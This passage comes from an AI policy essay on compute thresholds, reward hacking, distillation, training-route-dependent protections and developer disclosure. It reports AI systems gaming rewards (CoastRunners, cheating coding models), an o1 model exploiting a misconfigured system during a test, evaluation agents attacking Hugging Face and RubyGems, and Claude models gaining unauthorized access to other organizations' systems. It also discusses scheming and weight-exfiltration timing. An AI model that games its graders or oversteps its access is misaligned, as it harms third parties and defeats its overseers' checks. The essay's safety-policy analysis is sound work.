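Another possible trigger is the property planners care about, such as how well people can monitor a model. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would be how well people can monitor a model, though OpenAI didn't specify the test or the threshold. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, similarly argue that advances in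 capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinize AI. A rule about monitorability would apply whether looped layers, better pretraining or something nobody predicted made a model harder to monitor. But unless a company could forecast the result, it would learn that a model failed the test only after building it.

### What a count of operations leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model, securing it and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change this threshold, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

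The count covers work before release that is meant to improve the model, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so RL should count too. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining and the same again for RL. Pretraining alone would leave the model well under the 10²⁵ threshold, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The model would cross the threshold about two-thirds of the way through RL, and a regulator who tracked only pretraining would miss it.

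The threshold counts every operation equally, although an operation used for RL provides far less information than one used for pretraining and can change a model's behaviour in quite different ways. Systems I and R could have the same operation count.

Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the threshold. Under the rule of thumb in Ord's estimates, using 1,000 times as much of it improves results about as much as 100 times as much pretraining. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then perform like one trained with 10²⁶, ten times the threshold, while its official count stayed the same. The rule won't hold exactly for every model or task. Looped layers are a partial exception, because a model trained with loops also runs them during training, and those operations count.

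Training a model to imitate another weakens the threshold further. A student model can often learn what its teacher learned with a fraction of the compute. If regulators count the compute used to train the student and generate its examples, but not the compute used to train the teacher, a very capable student could stay below 10²⁵ operations.

The compute threshold is still useful. Regulators can estimate computation before a training run starts, which they can't do with most capabilities, and very large runs deserve attention whatever the method. The threshold works best as a first filter, but it is a poor one for models that get most of their ability from long reasoning or from a teacher model.

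### Reward hacking goes out of fashion and comes back

Research on reward hacking is an example of the bets that planners make about the route. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces his work on AI risk back to 2016, when he and several colleagues published a list of five practical safety problems, including reward hacking. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it could earn the reward by switching off its cameras.

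In December 2016 OpenAI described a real case in which its researchers had rewarded an agent for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players.

Then developers took another route. GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and the chatbots that followed were criticized mainly for inventing facts, insulting people and explaining how to do dangerous things. The burning boat seemed to have little to do with these problems. Work on flawed rewards continued, since RLHF is a form of RL. In 2022, for example, OpenAI researchers showed that optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes answers worse, as rated by a better judge. But someone deciding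 in 2021 where to start a career in AI safety could easily have concluded that game-playing agents belonged to the past.

The problem returned with outcome-based RL. When OpenAI tested its first o1 model on a hacking exercise in 2024, the target computer had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. Two years later, agents taking an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored.

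A good route forecast in 2021 would have been valuable because training researchers and building test environments takes years, and waiting for o1 meant starting late. The right forecast was that developers would first build language models and then train them with RL, not that they would use RL instead of language models. Gwern's 2016 and 2020 essays together suggested this sequence.

Safety research also turned out to be less tied to one technical route than it looked. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, partly because good rewards are hard to write by hand. A few years later OpenAI used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn GPT-3 into an assistant. A funder who sorted research by route in 2018 would have filed this work under game-playing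 agents, and might have cut its funding just before it became important for chatbots.

So it probably makes sense to keep small groups working on problems that would arise on unlikely routes. Unlike the institute in the worked decision, which could pursue only one plan, a research field can usually pursue several, so it loses less when a forecast is wrong.

### Which protections depend on the route?

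| Protection | If the developer relies mostly on imitation | If it relies mostly on outcome-based RL |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | Needed | Needed |
| Incident reporting | Needed | Needed |
| Outside testing | Needed | Needed |
| Checking who or what the model imitates | Very important | Less important |
| Closing loopholes in graders | Little to close | Very important |
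| Isolating the model during training | Rarely matters | Very important |
| Retraining a clean copy by imitation | Little to remove | Might help |
| Reading written reasoning | Probably informative | Depends on the reward and the architecture |

The first three are good investments on either route. A thief who steals a model gets its abilities whatever the training method, so security has to improve as capability does. Anthropic also didn't need a theory of RL to find its recent incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. That search had missed some transcripts, including one with a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million, and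 found nothing else as serious. All four cases happened in tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. Anyone who runs such tests can learn from that, whatever they are testing.

Outsiders sometimes find what a company misses. O'Keefe and Winter mention that independent researchers recently discovered that OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May.

Much of current policy is about such protections. Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, but none of the five principles he proposes for legislation names a training method. The principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. An evaluator could still examine a developer's training methods.

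Pausing model releases also helps on both routes. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause protects the public from misuse of those models. It does much less about a System R that misbehaves during training, because a model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face agents did.

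Distillation, or training one model to imitate another's outputs, depends much more on the route. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* suggests using it to keep the abilities a model learned through RL and leave behind the bad habits. The developer takes the pretrained model from before the RL and trains it to imitate the RL-trained model's successful work. This takes far less compute than repeating the RL, and the developer can choose the tasks and discard every attempt that looks like cheating. Discarding them all may be impossible during the original RL run, where many useful attempts are partly hacks.

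The filter has to be very good. The model from the earlier coding example cheats on 95% of attempts, so 1,000 attempts would include 950 cheats and 50 honest ones. A filter that catches 99% of the cheats and keeps all the honest work would leave about 10 cheats among 60 attempts, and the student would still cheat about 16% of the time. The filter would have to catch 99.9% of the cheats to get back to the original 2%. The version of the model that also became good at honest work cheated on only 39% of attempts, and the 99% filter would bring its student below 1%. It therefore seems important to first train the strong model not to hack, at least on the tasks chosen for distillation, as Redwood Research suggests.

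Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because the student could develop much the same internal structure as its teacher just by imitating harmless work very accurately. Any sufficiently capable model might also tend to become a schemer, in which case removing the RL would achieve little. Redwood Research considers this family of techniques mildly to moderately promising.

The architecture also matters. If the teacher thinks in neuralese, the student sees only the written results and has to work out much more for itself, so distillation would probably need more data and computation. It might still be practical if the developer added neuralese only during a fairly short RL stage. A planner considering investing in distillation would therefore want to know how much RL to expect and whether the model will still write down its reasoning.

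Reading that reasoning takes little effort or preparation, but it has already begun to be less useful as models do more without writing out their reasoning. The institute shouldn't rely on it as the only protection on either route.

If an institute spends four-fifths of its budget on protections it needs whatever the route, a route forecast can only redirect the remaining fifth. That is a good argument for getting the capability forecast right first. The route still matters, because how the institute spends that fifth may determine whether anyone notices if a system tries to get around its developer's controls.

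### How much should developers disclose?

Planners have to guess the future route partly because developers keep some details of their current methods private. For example, Anthropic's policy allows it to redact sensitive details of its training methods from published risk reports. In the worked decision, if disclosure raised a forecaster's accuracy from 65% to 85%, the average risk would fall from about 5.1% to 4.2%.

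A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress this spring would require the developers of the largest models to publish some information about how they train them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission would set the details. The required information would include training methods and data sources, according to AI Law Wiki's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act 2026*.

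A legal duty doesn't guarantee useful information. EU law already requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found none from the leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Even a published summary would be of limited use, because it might help somebody predict the results of imitation but wouldn't describe the tasks and graders used in RL.

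Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the American bill, has also proposed a more private arrangement. Under ARI (2026), developers would file confidential information with the government, accredited verifiers would examine the developers, and the government would publish an annual report with combined results. That would protect trade secrets, and a government institute could still plan with the details, but independent researchers would learn much less.

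The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, which would have the United States and China agree to slow AI development and make it safer. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends that nearly all research under the agreement be open to the public, including algorithms, code and documentation. Model weights, significant parts of the training data and some training settings would stay inside the data centres, in a database that no human could read directly. The public could buy computing time there, run experiments on partly trained models, or ask an AI to search the open records, which would include models' chains of thought.

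Outgoing information would be limited to about one megabyte per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes, so a thief would need the whole connection for about 23 days. Everything that left would also go into a public record. The limit would make theft slow and conspicuous, but not impossible.

The plan also addresses why companies choose a risky route. At present, a company may research neuralese because it fears a rival will do so first. If all companies could see each other's research, a company would know whether a rival had started, and it would gain little from a technique that competitors could copy at once. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that if regulators banned a training method, anyone could inspect the evidence behind the ban.

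The main drawback is that secret projects could use the published methods. The plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% if only approved reports, finished models and the researchers themselves could leave the secure sites, and 14% under the strictest security. The plan accepts this because it treats bad regulation as a bigger worry than secret projects. Someone more worried about secret projects could use the same numbers to argue for secrecy. The plan also depends on an agreement between two governments that don't trust each other, so planners can't count on it.

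For now, it is more realistic for companies to give a few outsiders access to internal information. METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report was limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work in a secure environment on its premises. Assessors with such access could ask how often models pass their training tasks, whether the graders have known loopholes, and how much computation a model does before it writes anything. They could then tell an institute which protections to prepare without publishing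 the company's training methods.
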